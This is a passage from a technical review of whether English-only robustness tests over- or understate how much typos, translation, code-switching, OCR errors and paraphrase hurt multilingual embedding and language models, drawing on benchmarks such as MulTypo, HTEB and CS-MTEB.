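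Some of the differences are probably noise. Typos should not make Gemma better at English, so its 2% gain roughly shows how much these figures can vary by chance. OLMo's low figure for Bengali also means little, because it looks like a floor effect. Its average there is only 20.3 before any typos, and two of the four Bengali tasks are multiple-choice tests with four options, where guessing would score 25.

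The languages' averages also cover different tasks. The Bengali average leaves out inference between sentences, which Qwen handles almost as well with 10% typos as without. The Greek average leaves out school maths, where typos lower Qwen's performance much more. Bengali may therefore look more sensitive than it is, and Greek more robust.

Comparisons among English, French, German, Arabic and Hindi are fairer because only these languages have all five tasks. Among them, only Hindi loses more than English in every family by both measures. Hindi loses 4.3 points for Gemma, where English gains 1.1; 4.1 points for Qwen, where English loses 3.5; and 2.3 points for OLMo, where English loses 1.7. This result is probably the table's most reliable support for the understatement view, although the difference is only 0.6 points for Qwen and OLMo. French, German and Arabic each lose more than English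 in two families and less in the third.

Two smaller results also support this view. In the translation task, typos did less harm when the model translated from English than when it translated into English, especially from Armenian and Georgian. However, the model also writes in a different language in each direction, so the typos may not explain the whole difference. On 60 harder maths problems, frequent typos usually lowered Qwen models' scores more in Bengali and Russian than in English, German or French, though with so few problems, one extra mistake lowers a score by 1.7 points. But in a separate study, which took its typos from Wikipedia's edit history, performance fell most in English.

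### How far results on generative models carry over

Some embedding models are built on the generative models in these tests. Qwen3-Embedding starts from a Qwen3 language model and EmbeddingGemma from a Gemma 3 model, so each inherits its base model's tokeniser and pretraining. If Qwen's weakness with misspelled Bengali comes from the tokeniser or the pretraining, the embedding model probably starts with it too. Later training does not necessarily remove it. Zhao and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised scores, but typos still lowered them by about as much as before, and sometimes more.

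The size of the drop is much less likely to carry over, because the tasks are different. A generative model that misreads one word of a maths problem can go wrong at every later step, whereas an embedding model only has to place the text near others with a similar meaning. Of the five tasks, inference between sentences is probably the closest to embedding, and it was among the least sensitive. But a search query may have only three or four words, which leaves little context to make up for a typo.

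Model size is another reason to be cautious about inferring an embedding model's sensitivity from that of a related generative model. At a 10% typo rate, Gemma's relative drop shrinks from 9.9% in the smallest instruction-tuned model to 3.7% in the largest, while larger embedding models lost about as much as smaller ones to the rewritings in PTEB and HTEB. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the perturbations differ. MulTypo gives good reason to test embedding models on misspelled Hindi and Bengali, but its results for generative models cannot replace that test.

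### Synonyms in English, Czech and Ukrainian captions

Mudryi and Laba provide the most direct evidence from an embedding model. They tested a version of OpenCLIP, which places captions and pictures in the same vector space so that a user can search for a picture by describing it. They took English and Ukrainian captions of the same pictures, had GPT-4o replace one noun with a synonym, and counted how often the right picture still ranked first. They later repeated the experiment in Czech.

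| Language | Original captions | One noun replaced | Drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.6 | 30.4 | 11.2 | 27% |
| Czech | 32.8 | 15.5 | 17.2 | 53% |
| Ukrainian | 32.1 | 10.9 | 21.2 | 66% |

Here English tests greatly understate sensitivity by both measures. The drops are smaller when the right picture can appear anywhere in the first five results, but the pattern is the same, with a drop of 5.0 points in English and 10.3 in Ukrainian.

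Some of the Ukrainian synonyms were wrong. Mudryi and Laba checked 500 of them, but none of the English ones, and judged 84.6% correct. Most of the rest changed the meaning. If the 15.4% of faulty replacements fell evenly across the captions, and each one turned a correct result into a wrong one, they would account for at most 4.9 points of the drop (15.4% of 32.1). The remaining 16.3 points would still exceed the whole English drop. Faulty synonyms therefore don't explain the gap, at least if the 500 were typical.

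Another experiment supports the exposure explanation. Mudryi and Laba trained the model further on ordinary Ukrainian captions, without added synonyms. Its score rose to 39.3 on the original captions and to 23.1 after replacement, so the drop shrank from 21.2 points to 16.2. Adding captions with synonyms to the training data reduced the drop to 13.9. Training on more Ukrainian clearly made the model less sensitive, although part of the gain may come from familiarity with the style of the captions, since the training and test captions came from the same collection.

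They suggest that Czech lost less than Ukrainian because XLM-RoBERTa's vocabulary covers it better and because the Czech captions are shorter, but they did not test either explanation separately. The results also come from only one model, which matches text to pictures, so they may not hold for the text-only models in PTEB and HTEB. Even so, the gap is far larger than any in MulTypo.

### Queries that mix two languages

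An English-only test can also understate sensitivity by leaving out things that multilingual users do, such as mixing languages in a query. Zeng and colleagues cite an analysis of Bing's search logs in which mixed-language queries made up about 27% of entertainment traffic. Their own experiments use the original English queries as a clean-text control.

On four hand-written English–Chinese sets, two English-only embedding models lost about 12 points on average, while the seven multilingual models lost between 2.4 and 7.0. Keyword search, which uses no embeddings, lost 6.6. Multilingual training evidently helps, but every model lost points.

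CS-MTEB extends this to 11 tasks of seven types and uses a language model to write the mixed text. It mixes English with nine languages, four of which appear here. The scores are averages over the seven task types.

| Model | Original score | Drop with Chinese | Drop with Japanese | Drop with German | Drop with Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 (English only) | 55.9 | 15.2 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.9 |
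| Arctic-Embed-m-v2.0 | 54.6 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 64.1 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 |

The largest relative drop is 27%, for e5-large-v2 with Chinese. This model loses 4 points more with Chinese than with Spanish, as does Arctic-Embed, although Zeng and colleagues say that e5-large-v2's losses are similar whether the other language is close to English or distant. Qwen3 is the only model for which the choice of language makes hardly any difference.

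Much of Qwen3's drop comes from AskUbuntu, the only dataset in the reranking task. Qwen3's score there falls from 63 to between 36 and 37 whichever language is mixed in. It loses only 4 to 7 points on the five retrieval datasets, where the queries undergo the same kind of change. Without reranking, its average drop shrinks from about 7 points to between 3 and 4. Because the AskUbuntu drop is nearly the same for every language, it suggests a peculiarity of the dataset or its set-up more than a general weakness with mixed queries, so the remaining tasks are a better guide.

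Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the tokeniser caused the lower scores on English–Chinese queries. They added whole Chinese words to the vocabularies of the two English-only models and gave each new word the average vector of its English translations. This raised e5-large-v2's score on these queries from 35.3 to 43.5, compared with 47.2 on the original English. The score for all-MiniLM-L12-v2 rose from 30.1 to 37.7, compared with 42.5. Both models recovered roughly two-thirds of their losses.

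This result supports tokenisation as an explanation less strongly than it seems to, because the experiment gave each new word a meaning as well as its own token. In effect, it gave an English model a Chinese–English dictionary. A model that kept the fragments and learned their meaning might have recovered just as much.

The code-switching results show that English-only tests miss a real source of loss. They don't show that a given perturbation does more harm in Chinese than in English, because the control is English and no matching test starts from clean Chinese. Some of the loss is also cross-lingual, since the model has to match Chinese words to English documents. Teams whose users mix languages should add this loss to their estimates, but the results are of little use to teams whose users write only Chinese.

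### Scanned pages

Scanning errors resemble typos in that they change individual characters, and there is good evidence of their effect on embedding models from a test with a clean-text control. Michail and colleagues tested whether two multilingual models could pick out the translation of a German or French sentence from five candidates, four of which were close in meaning but wrong. On clean text, the models chose correctly 90.5% and 87.1% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy fell when the candidates contained simulated scanning errors and the query was clean.

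| Scan | Wrong characters, German / French | Drop, gte-multilingual-base | Drop, multilingual-e5-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear modern print | 0.4% / 0.6% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blackletter type (German) or distorted scan (French) | 2.8% / 2.4% | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Speckled paper | 5.4% / 5.1% | 9.2 | 10.7 |

Blackletter, an old German typeface, and the distorted French scans did more harm than speckled paper, despite causing about half as many character errors. Speckles often add stray marks, while blackletter leads the software to mistake one letter for another. The likely reason for the greater harm is that blackletter's fewer errors still broke up about as many of the pieces the model splits words into.

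A drop of 9 to 13 points is large, but the main test has no English, so it cannot show whether an English scan would have understated it. German and French are two of the best-covered languages after English. On speckled pages, where both languages had the same kind of damage, each model lost similar amounts on the two. The first model lost about 10 points on German and 8 on French, and the second lost about 11 on each.

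Michail and colleagues then trained the models to place clean sentences near copies with random errors in 5% of their characters, using only 20,000 sentence pairs and about 20 minutes on one graphics card. With pairs from TED talks, the first model's score on blackletter and distorted scans rose by 4.3 points. Its score on clean text also rose, by 2.6 points, so the drop from clean text to these scans only shrank from 11.4 to 9.7 points. On speckled pages, the drop grew slightly, from 9.2 to 9.6. The training improved the model without making it much more robust, so the results support the exposure explanation less than the higher scores alone suggest. However, 20,000 pairs are very few compared with a model's pretraining data. Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) have since adapted models to a wider range of digitised European texts.

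Evidence from Punjab's legislative archives is weaker than it first appears. In *Reading Beyond OCR Noise*, Deshpande, Mondal and colleagues (2026) built a search system for about 200,000 scanned pages from the Indian state's legislature, mostly in Hindi and Punjabi with some English. They tested embedding models on 200 questions, using a measure of how highly the right page ranked. BGE-M3 scored 0.775, Multilingual-E5-Large 0.620 and LaBSE 0.320. The researchers did not run the same questions on a clean transcript, so these scores don't separate the effect of scanning errors from the difficulty of the questions. They also did not break the scores down by language.

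The closest thing to a control is a comparison of four OCR systems. On 20 hand-transcribed pages, the system that Deshpande and colleagues built got 80% of words right, while the other three got 89% or 90%. Retrieval scores using text from the four systems ranged only from 0.810 to 0.825, so the extra accuracy made hardly any difference. That may be because the search system can rewrite a query that finds nothing useful, so the result is weak evidence of how sensitive an embedding model would be on its own.

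Better transcription made more difference in a test on documents in 15 languages. *Retrieval or Representation?* (Asenov, Goldwater and colleagues, 2026) kept the search method the same and changed the OCR system and the text preparation. Keyword search found the right page among its first five results up to 8.9 points more often on average. Most of the gain came from the OCR system for Arabic, Japanese and Vietnamese, and from reducing inflected words to a basic form for Czech, Slovenian and Croatian. Two embedding models also gained from better transcription, but on pages full of figures, not in the multilingual test. Again, there was no perfect transcript to compare with.

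### Romanised text, missing accents and dialect

Some perturbations hardly exist in English. Many people who write Hindi on a phone use Latin letters, so the sentence "एक आदमी गिटार बजा रहा है" ("A man is playing a guitar") becomes something like "ek aadmi guitar baja raha hai". Unlike a typo, which changes one or two letters, romanisation changes all of them, so a tokeniser that works on characters will produce no common pieces from the words in the two versions. Romanised Hindi also has no single correct spelling, and another writer might type "admi" or "bajaa".

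Leaving out accents is a smaller change, but it is systematic. A French speaker who types without a cedilla will write "lecon" every time, and as the tokeniser example showed, that replaces one of the word's two pieces. English has so few accents that an English test would almost never include this change. Dialect writing changes more, because spelling, vocabulary and grammar can all differ from the standard language at once.

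The argument for understatement here is that an English test that omits a perturbation in effect treats it as harmless. Most of the tests above also omit these perturbations. Zeng and colleagues say that their benchmark does not cover romanisation or spelling variation. MulTypo imitates slips on physical keyboards, so it does not cover deliberate spelling choices or phone keyboards with autocorrect.

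Historical Luxembourgish is similar to dialect writing. Michail, Raclé and colleagues collected old newspaper articles with outdated spelling and scanning errors (*Adapting Multilingual Embedding Models to Historical Luxembourgish*). One multilingual model matched sentences from these articles to their modern translations with 83.8% average accuracy. After the training on random German and French errors described above, it reached 88.0%, even though the training included no Luxembourgish. Training on errors in one language may therefore help with errors in a related one. If this holds more widely, what models learn from English typos could carry over to other languages, which would narrow the gap that the exposure explanation predicts. However, the articles have no clean version in modern spelling, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from robustness.

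Translation-matching tests like this one can also be too easy. If all the wrong candidates are about something else, a model can lose much detail and still pick the right one. Chen, Heffernan and colleagues (2023), in *xSIM++*, added altered English sentences that are hard to tell apart from the right translation. They then used embeddings to collect sentence pairs in several low-resource languages and trained translation systems on those pairs. Scores on the harder test predicted the quality of those systems better than scores on the original test did. Easy candidates could hide sensitivity in the same way, and this would be hardest to notice in the languages with the fewest test sets.

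## Whether translating the test text makes it harder or easier

A third view is that nobody can yet tell from these comparisons whether English tests overstate or understate sensitivity, because the tests cited for both other views differ in more than language. In HTEB, for example, the English classification tasks use product reviews, messages from bank customers and commands to a voice assistant, while the multilingual ones use Zulu news and Hindi social media posts. If rewriting lowers the English scores more, the cause may be English itself, or messages to a bank may depend more on exact wording than news does.

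Frank and Afli acknowledge this problem. *A Comparative Evaluation of BERT-Based and LLM-Based Models for Indic Sentence Similarity* (2026) gives a similar warning about two sets of Marathi sentence pairs, one translated from English and one that annotators rated in Marathi. The sets differ in content and annotation, so translation alone cannot explain a difference in scores between them.

We can still examine the differences one at a time, starting with HTEB's Language axis. We start there because it contributes most to the gap between English and multilingual data, and translating an English text is a different kind of test from translating a Zulu one.

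### How much of the gap comes from translation

HTEB's total is the average of its three axes, so each axis contributes a third of its English–multilingual difference to the overall gap. The last column shows the same calculation for the four models evaluated on both sets of tests.

| Axis | Drop on English data | Drop on multilingual data | Contribution to the gap | Contribution, four shared models |
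|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical/Stylistic | 4.07 | 2.42 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Length | 5.04 | 2.92 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Language | 16.12 | 0.79 | 5.11 | 2.14 |
| Total | 8.41 | 2.04 | 6.37 | 3.52 |

Translation accounts for 80% of the gap over all models and 61% for the four shared ones. The full gap is 6.37 points over all models and 3.52 for the shared ones, but averaging only the other two axes gives 1.89 and 2.06. The choice of embedding models therefore affects the gap mainly through translation.

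Four of the eleven models in the English tests, all of them English-only, lose between 25 and 31 points on the Language axis. A model trained on very little Turkish will do badly on Turkish sentences however well it handles rewording in English. Frank and Afli warn against treating these losses as a lack of robustness for someone who uses the model only in English. Jasper-600M, which covers English and Chinese, loses 14.1 points, and the five multilingual models lose between 5.2 and 10.8, so missing language coverage explains the largest losses but not all of them.

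Translation also changes which models rank highest. Frank and Afli compared the models' rankings on the original English texts and on the rewritten ones using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.74 for the Lexical/Stylistic axis and only 0.37 for the Language axis. A team that picks a model by its total HTEB score on English data is partly selecting for command of other languages, which is useful for a multilingual product but is a poor guide to how the model handles typos or paraphrases.

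### Out of English, or into a better-supported language

HTEB's five target languages are Spanish, French, German, Turkish and Arabic, and Frank and Afli exclude the text's own language when they know it. An English sentence is therefore always translated out of the language that embedding models usually handle best, while a Zulu headline is always translated into a language with much more training text. One would expect translation to lower scores for the English sentence and raise them for the Zulu headline, at least sometimes.

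Translation can also change the task itself. The similarity dataset for Indian languages pairs an English sentence with one in a language such as Assamese or Bengali, as the subsets in jaygala24's *indic_sts* show. If both sentences are translated into French, the model no longer has to compare across languages. In search tasks, translation can add a cross-language comparison, because the model has to match a query translated from Korean into German with documents that are still in Korean.

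| Original text | After translation | Expected effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Two English sentences | Two German sentences | Lower, because models know English best |
| Zulu headlines | French headlines | Possibly higher, because models know French better |
| An English and an Odia sentence | Two Spanish sentences | Possibly higher, because the pair now shares a language |
| A Korean query and Korean documents | A Turkish query and Korean documents | Lower, because query and documents no longer share a language |

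The expected effects are inferences from how HTEB works, because Frank and Afli report the Language axis for each embedding model but not for each source language. If the inferences are right, the multilingual average of 0.79 points combines losses on some datasets with gains on others, while nearly all of the English changes are losses. The difference between 16.12 and 0.79 would then mostly reflect the texts' source languages and provide very little evidence about whether models are more fragile in English.

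Bad translation probably doesn't explain the English losses. Human raters gave the translations of English texts an average quality of 4.28 out of 5, the highest of the three axes. Frank and Afli also had people rate the similarity of 40 sentence pairs before and after translation, and 90% of the ratings changed by at most one point.

The five target languages differ in difficulty, however. *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) tested multilingual-e5-base on collections that held the relevant documents both in English and in translation, and measured how often the first ten results contained both versions. With English queries on one dataset, the model scored 59.0 when the translations were in Spanish but only 15.5 when they were in Arabic. Further training to align the languages raised these scores to 65.6 and 60.3, so most of Arabic's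 disadvantage came from the model's training rather than the language itself.

A large amount of training text does not guarantee good alignment either. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compared how well eight models matched English sentences with their German, French and Hindi translations. Qwen3-Embedding appeared to do very well in German but may have done worse than even some generative translation models in Hindi and in French, a language with plenty of text.

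HTEB's Translation figures therefore depend somewhat on chance. Each run draws one target language for a whole dataset, so three runs cover at most three of the five languages. A model that is good at German and poor at Arabic can move up or down the ranking depending on the language drawn. Frank and Afli measured how well the models' rankings on English data agreed between runs, and Kendall's tau was 0.78 for Translation, the lowest of the eight rewritings, compared with 0.95 for paraphrasing.

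### One target language or several

Cross-Translation, the other rewriting on this axis, varies the target language from text to text. Unlike code-switching, it never mixes languages within a text. In Frank and Afli's example, Translation turns both guitar sentences into German, while Cross-Translation turns one into German ("Ein Mann singt und spielt Gitarre") and the other into Spanish ("Un hombre está tocando la guitarra").

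Averaged over three embedding models, Translation lowered English scores by 11.3 points and Cross-Translation by 16.5. The drops were 12.2 and 16.8 when Qwen3-8B wrote the translations instead of Gemma, so the result isn't specific to Gemma. The three models include the English-only all-mpnet-base-v2, which inflates both average drops. The multilingual Jina-Embeddings-v5-Small lost only 4.5 and 6.3 points.

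Cross-Translation is harder because the model must also align the target languages with each other. The problem is clearest in clustering, where a poorly aligned model given news in five languages may sort it by language instead of by topic.

In search tasks, Translation and Cross-Translation should lower scores by about the same amount. The documents stay in English, so every translated query has to be matched to text in another language, whether or not the other queries share its language. Search and reranking make up six of the 19 English datasets. If the two rewritings do lower scores equally on those six, Cross-Translation's extra 5.2-point average drop must come entirely from the other 13, where it would lower scores by about 7.6 points more than Translation on average.

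Users should look at the Translation and Cross-Translation figures separately, because HTEB's Language score averages the two and matches neither case. A company that opens a German site with German documents is closer to the Translation case, while a support desk that groups complaints from across Europe is closer to Cross-Translation.

### What the individual datasets show

If translation helps text in poorly supported languages, HTEB's African and Indian datasets should show only small drops, or even gains. The table shows the average change for the four models evaluated on both the English and the multilingual tests. These figures combine all three axes, so they test the idea only indirectly.

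| Task | Language of the original texts | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking | Arabic | +2.2 |
| Pair classification | Indonesian | +1.0 |
| News classification | Zulu | +0.8 |
| Retrieval | Danish | +0.4 |
| Sentiment classification | Hindi | +0.2 |
| News clustering | 16 languages, mostly African | −0.1 |
| Pair classification | German, English, French, Italian | −0.1 |
| Relatedness | 14 languages and varieties, including Hausa and Telugu | −1.5 |
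| Clustering of academic texts | Polish | −1.6 |
| Retrieval | Korean | −4.0 |
| Similarity (STS17) | 9 languages, including English and Korean | −5.0 |
| Reranking | Japanese | −5.7 |
| Similarity | English paired with Indian languages | −6.2 |

These results are compatible with the first inference but don't give it much support. Scores on Zulu news rose slightly and those on mostly African news barely moved, while scores on Japanese and Korean search fell 4 to 6 points, which fits the inference. But the largest gain was in Arabic, which is well enough supported to be one of HTEB's own target languages. The original scores on the African datasets were also low, at 28 to 50, so they had less room to fall.

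The results support the second inference less well. The English–Odia dataset has the largest average loss of all 13, although translating its pairs into one language should make them easier. Llama-Nemotron-8B gained, but the other three shared models lost between 5.6 and 13.1 points, and BGE-M3 lost 7.5.

The totals could still hide a gain from translation if the losses on the other two axes were large enough. F2LLM-v2-4B fell from 53.4 to 40.3 on this dataset. If its score on the Language axis had stayed at 53.4, the other two axes would have had to average 33.8, an average drop of almost 20 points. Over all 13 datasets, this model lost an average of 2.8 points on the Lexical/Stylistic axis and 4.2 on the Length axis. A drop of 20 is possible on one unusual dataset, but it seems more likely that translation lowered the score too.

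There are three possible reasons. Cross-Translation makes up half of the axis and leaves the two sentences in different languages, so it removes none of the cross-lingual difficulty. Gemma may also translate Odia or Assamese less accurately than English. Finally, sharing a language probably helps well-aligned models only a little. In Reimers and Gurevych's experiment, training on parallel data removed most of the difference between English–Spanish and Spanish pairs, and most of HTEB's multilingual models have presumably had some similar training.

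STS17 cannot settle the question because it mixes same-language and cross-language pairs. According to the documentation of Sentence Transformers, a widely used software library for embedding models, the original dataset has same-language pairs in English, Arabic and Spanish, and pairs that match English with Arabic, Spanish or Turkish. Translation should make the cross-language pairs easier, while Cross-Translation makes the same-language pairs harder, and the average loss of 5 points does not separate these effects.

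### Why one model gains 3.23 points

Four of the nine models in the multilingual tests gained on the Language axis. Paraphrase-Multilingual-MPNet gained the most, and the other three gained less than a point each (0.83, 0.27 and 0.01).

Its training explains part of this. Sentence Transformers, which publishes the model, says on its *Pretrained Models* page that its multilingual models give similar vectors to the same text in different languages. According to its *Paraphrase Data*, a closely related model learned from an English teacher model and parallel data for more than 50 languages, as in Reimers and Gurevych's method. A model trained this way should lose little when its input is translated.

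That explains a small loss but not a gain. If the model gave a Zulu headline and its French translation the same vector, translating the headline would not change the score. Scores can rise only if the model embeds the original texts less accurately than their translations.

This could happen because translation replaces languages missing from the model's page with ones the model supports. The page for Sentence Transformers' *paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2* lists Turkish and Canadian French but not Odia, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba or Zulu, all of which appear in HTEB's multilingual datasets. The model also had the lowest original average of the nine models (55.5), so it had more room to improve.

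The limit on input length may add a little to the gain, but only for longer texts. The model's page also gives Sentence Transformers' maximum input length as 128 tokens, or word pieces. A long Zulu text probably breaks into more pieces than its French translation, so it might exceed the limit while the translation fits.

The two Language rewritings test these explanations better than the dataset totals do. Putting both sentences of a pair into one language can help only under Translation, but moving text into better-supported languages can also help under Cross-Translation. Frank and Afli found that Paraphrase-Multilingual-MPNet and Jina-Embeddings-v5-Small gained under both, so better-supported target languages are the more convincing explanation for these models. Jina's case is especially useful because it lost 5.4 points on the Language axis in the English tests and gained 0.8 in the multilingual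 ones, although that gain is small enough to be partly chance.

Such a gain is not a sign of robustness for a team that serves Zulu speakers, because its users' text will still be in Zulu. The team might try translating that text before embedding it, which HTEB's results suggest could help a model with poor coverage of the language. HTEB does not include English as a target language, but it would be an obvious one to test.

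HTEB also doesn't test translation from English into a poorly supported language. *A Comparative Evaluation of BERT-Based and LLM-Based Models for Indic Sentence Similarity* uses a method that could test this. It translates 1,500 English sentence pairs into each of ten Indian languages with Google Translate and keeps the English similarity ratings. Because every language gets the same pairs, a difference between Hindi and English scores, for example, cannot come from the choice of sentences, though it can still come from translation errors that make the original ratings wrong. If Frank and Afli added such languages to their five targets, both the English and multilingual drops on the Language axis would probably grow, the latter because French or Korean text would sometimes be translated into a less well-supported language. The 5.11 points that this axis contributes to the gap therefore depend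 on which target languages Frank and Afli chose.

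## Whether a perturbation is equally strong in every language

Drops can be compared between languages only if the texts in each language were damaged equally. A tester can set the same typo rate everywhere, or give a language model the same instruction to paraphrase, and still change the texts in some languages much more than in others. The language with the largest drop may simply be the one whose texts were changed the most.

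### What a 10% typo rate means

In MulTypo, a rate of 10% means one typo for every ten words, but languages divide the same sentence into different numbers of words. Turkish fits "from your houses" into one word, "evlerinizden". *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) used a language-inference test with the same 5,010 items in every language. By its word counts, an average item has 20.9 words in Turkish, 27.5 in English and 31.8 in Hindi. A 10% rate would therefore put about two typos into an average item in Turkish and three in Hindi.

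Putting the same number of typos into each item would not make the test equally strong in every language. One wrong letter leaves most of a 12-letter word like the Turkish "evlerinizden" readable, but if the word does become unreadable, more of the sentence is lost than with a short word. In inflected words, one wrong letter often produces another correct form of the same word. In a French example from Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, "je veux" ("I want") becomes "je veut", which is ungrammatical but still clear.

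Scripts differ in what counts as one character. Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2023), in *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, found that the types of error vary greatly between languages. One of their examples is the Hindi word for "school", स्कूल, misspelled as सकउल. The misspelling omits the mark that joins the first two consonants and writes the vowel as a separate letter, which a computer counts as two changed characters. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues collected only misspellings that differ from the correct word by one character, so their method would miss this one.

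Chinese has no direct equivalent of a slip on a letter key. Most people type the sound of a word in Latin letters (Pinyin), then pick the characters from a list, so a mistake can replace a whole character with another that sounds the same. Zhao and colleagues say that MulTypo cannot yet handle Chinese for this reason and would have to imitate both mistyped Pinyin and wrong picks from the list. Cooper Stickland and colleagues found such sound-alike errors only in Chinese. They also found kanji conversion errors in Japanese and anglicised spellings in Turkish.

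Another way to set the perturbation rate is to ask language experts how much noise looks realistic. Researchers took requests for flight information, replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the words with errors from Wikipedia's edit history, and looked for the highest rate at which experts still judged about 95% of the requests realistic. That rate was 5% for Hindi, 10% for French and Spanish, and 20% for German. For Chinese and Japanese, experts judged only 86% and 92% of requests realistic at the chosen 10% rate, so the researchers left both languages out of their benchmark. They also dropped the Turkish flight requests because the supposedly clean text already lacked many accents and an expert could not tell the old errors from the new ones.

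A tester therefore has to choose between equal rates, which are better for learning which language a model handles worse, and realistic rates, which are better for predicting what users will experience. The two can lead to opposite conclusions, as the Wikipedia study's figures for German and Hindi will show.

### Misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history

The main evidence from typos for the overstatement view comes from Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues. They searched the edit histories of 320,000 Wikipedia pages for words that an editor had replaced with a word one character different, and treated the old version as a typo. This gave them a dictionary of misspellings in six languages, from 3,300 entries in Hindi to 15,000 in German, which they used to replace words in test sentences.

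Researchers fine-tuned nine language models with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters, none of them an embedding model. They tested the models on language inference, intent classification (recognising what a user wants), and finding names of people, places and organisations. On language inference, perturbing the text lowered the scores of eight models most in English, while Falcon-7B's fell equally in English and German. The multilingual model mBERT lost 10.6 points in English but only 3.0 in Hindi.

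The English test contained more misspellings. The researchers tried to misspell 20% of the words in each text, up to four words, in every language, but they could only replace words that the dictionary covered. English had almost three times as many entries as Hindi, which is probably the main reason that 14% of English words were misspelled, compared with 9% of Hindi words.

The misspellings also fell on different kinds of word in different languages. In English, 4,475 of them were in verbs, nearly twice as many as in German (2,537), Spanish (2,240) or French (2,227). Articles and similar small words accounted for between 2,200 and 2,513 misspellings in each of those three languages, compared with 901 in English. A misspelled verb can easily change whether one sentence follows from another, while a misspelled "the" rarely does. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues offer this as a reason for the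 large English drop. Their word-labeling software did not support Hindi or Turkish, so the comparison leaves them out.

Some of the supposed typos are different words. The paper's Hindi example replaces "और" ("and") with "रख" ("keep"), and Zhao and colleagues note that the collection includes such changes of meaning. They tested one Gemma model with three kinds of typo at the same rates. With 70% of words affected, its score on school maths problems was 38.8 with MulTypo's keyboard slips, 16.4 with Wikipedia's typos and 12.0 with random errors. The same typo rate can therefore mean perturbations of different strength, even within one language.

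### Correcting for the amount of noise

A rough correction is to divide each drop by the percentage of words misspelled. For mT5-13B, the largest model in the Wikipedia study, this gives

$$\text{English: } \frac{5.25}{13.98} = 0.38 \qquad \text{Hindi: } \frac{5.11}{9.23} = 0.55$$

so the model loses 0.38 points for each 1% of English words misspelled and 0.55 points in Hindi. English has the larger drop before the correction and the smaller one after it. The table shows the same calculation for all six languages.

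| Language | Misspelled words per item | Share of words misspelled | Drop, mT5-13B | Drop per 1% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.8 | 14.0% | 5.25 | 0.38 |
| German | 3.4 | 12.6% | 4.36 | 0.35 |
| Spanish | 3.2 | 11.0% | 4.21 | 0.38 |
| French | 3.5 | 11.4% | 3.86 | 0.34 |
| Hindi | 2.9 | 9.2% | 5.11 | 0.55 |
| Turkish | 3.2 | 15.5% | 3.41 | 0.22 |

After the correction, English is no longer unusual among the European languages, and only Hindi stands out as more sensitive. Turkish had the highest share of misspelled words but the smallest drop, so an English test would overstate this model's sensitivity in Turkish with or without the correction. Dividing the drop by the number of misspelled words per item instead leads to the same conclusions, with 1.7 points per word in Hindi, 1.4 in English and 1.1 in Turkish.

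The reversal between English and Hindi is not typical of the other models, though. Eight of the nine have results in Hindi:

| Model | Drop, English | Drop, Hindi | Per 1% of words, English | Per 1% of words, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 10.61 | 2.97 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| XLM-R | 9.58 | 3.49 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| mT5-300M | 8.08 | 1.91 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| mT5-580M | 10.20 | 5.11 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| mT5-1B | 8.44 | 5.13 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
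| mT5-3B | 7.01 | 4.16 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| BLOOM-7B | 7.06 | 4.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| mT5-13B | 5.25 | 5.11 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Averaged over these models, the English drop is twice the Hindi drop before the correction and about a third larger after it. Unequal noise therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference. mBERT and XLM-R, the two smallest non-mT5 models in the table, still lose about twice as much in English after the correction.

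Model size seems to affect the difference between languages. The English drop was half as large in the 13-billion-parameter mT5 model as in the 580-million-parameter one, while the Hindi drop was 5.11 points in both. If larger models mainly get better at handling English typos, an English test would be more likely to understate sensitivity in Hindi as models grow. But this evidence comes from a single model family, and its smallest model doesn't fit the pattern.

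The correction assumes that the drop in score is proportional to the noise, so that twice as many typos cause twice the drop. Tests by Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is tolerable for language inference. With MulTypo's typos, their Gemma model's score on this task fell by 6.5 points when the typo rate rose from 10% to 40%, and by another 6.1 when it rose from 40% to 70%. On school maths, the same increases lowered the score by 11.1 points and then by only 3.9, so the assumption would fail badly there. With Wikipedia's typos, even the language inference score fell faster at the second increase, by 11.4 points after an initial 7.5. Both increases in typo rate are also much larger than the gap that needs correcting, from 9% to 14%.

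For mT5-13B, the reversal needs a much weaker assumption. The English drop is only 0.14 points larger than the Hindi one, or seven of the 5,010 test items. If cutting the English noise from 14% to 9% would shrink the English drop by more than that, Hindi is the more sensitive language at equal noise. For mBERT, the English drop would have to shrink by more than 7 points to match the Hindi one, which is very unlikely with only a third less noise.

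Such a calculation cannot correct for the kinds of word affected, or for typos that change the right answer. These typos could be a serious problem. When Cooper Stickland and colleagues added Wikipedia errors to the same language-inference test, their experts considered error rates above 5% unrealistic, partly because the errors sometimes changed the correct label. The Wikipedia study exceeded 5% in every language, so some of its drops in performance are probably not model failures. English may have more of these cases because it had more misspelled verbs.

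The other two tasks give less support for English being the most sensitive language. In intent classification, the same eight models lost an average of 0.60 points in English and 0.88 in Hindi, although the Hindi test again had less noise (9%, against 14% in English). Hindi lost more than English in five of the eight models before correction and in seven after it. These drops are tiny, since each of the 1,400 queries is worth 0.07 points, and the Hindi queries are machine translations. Still, the difference between the languages is in the opposite direction from the one in language inference.

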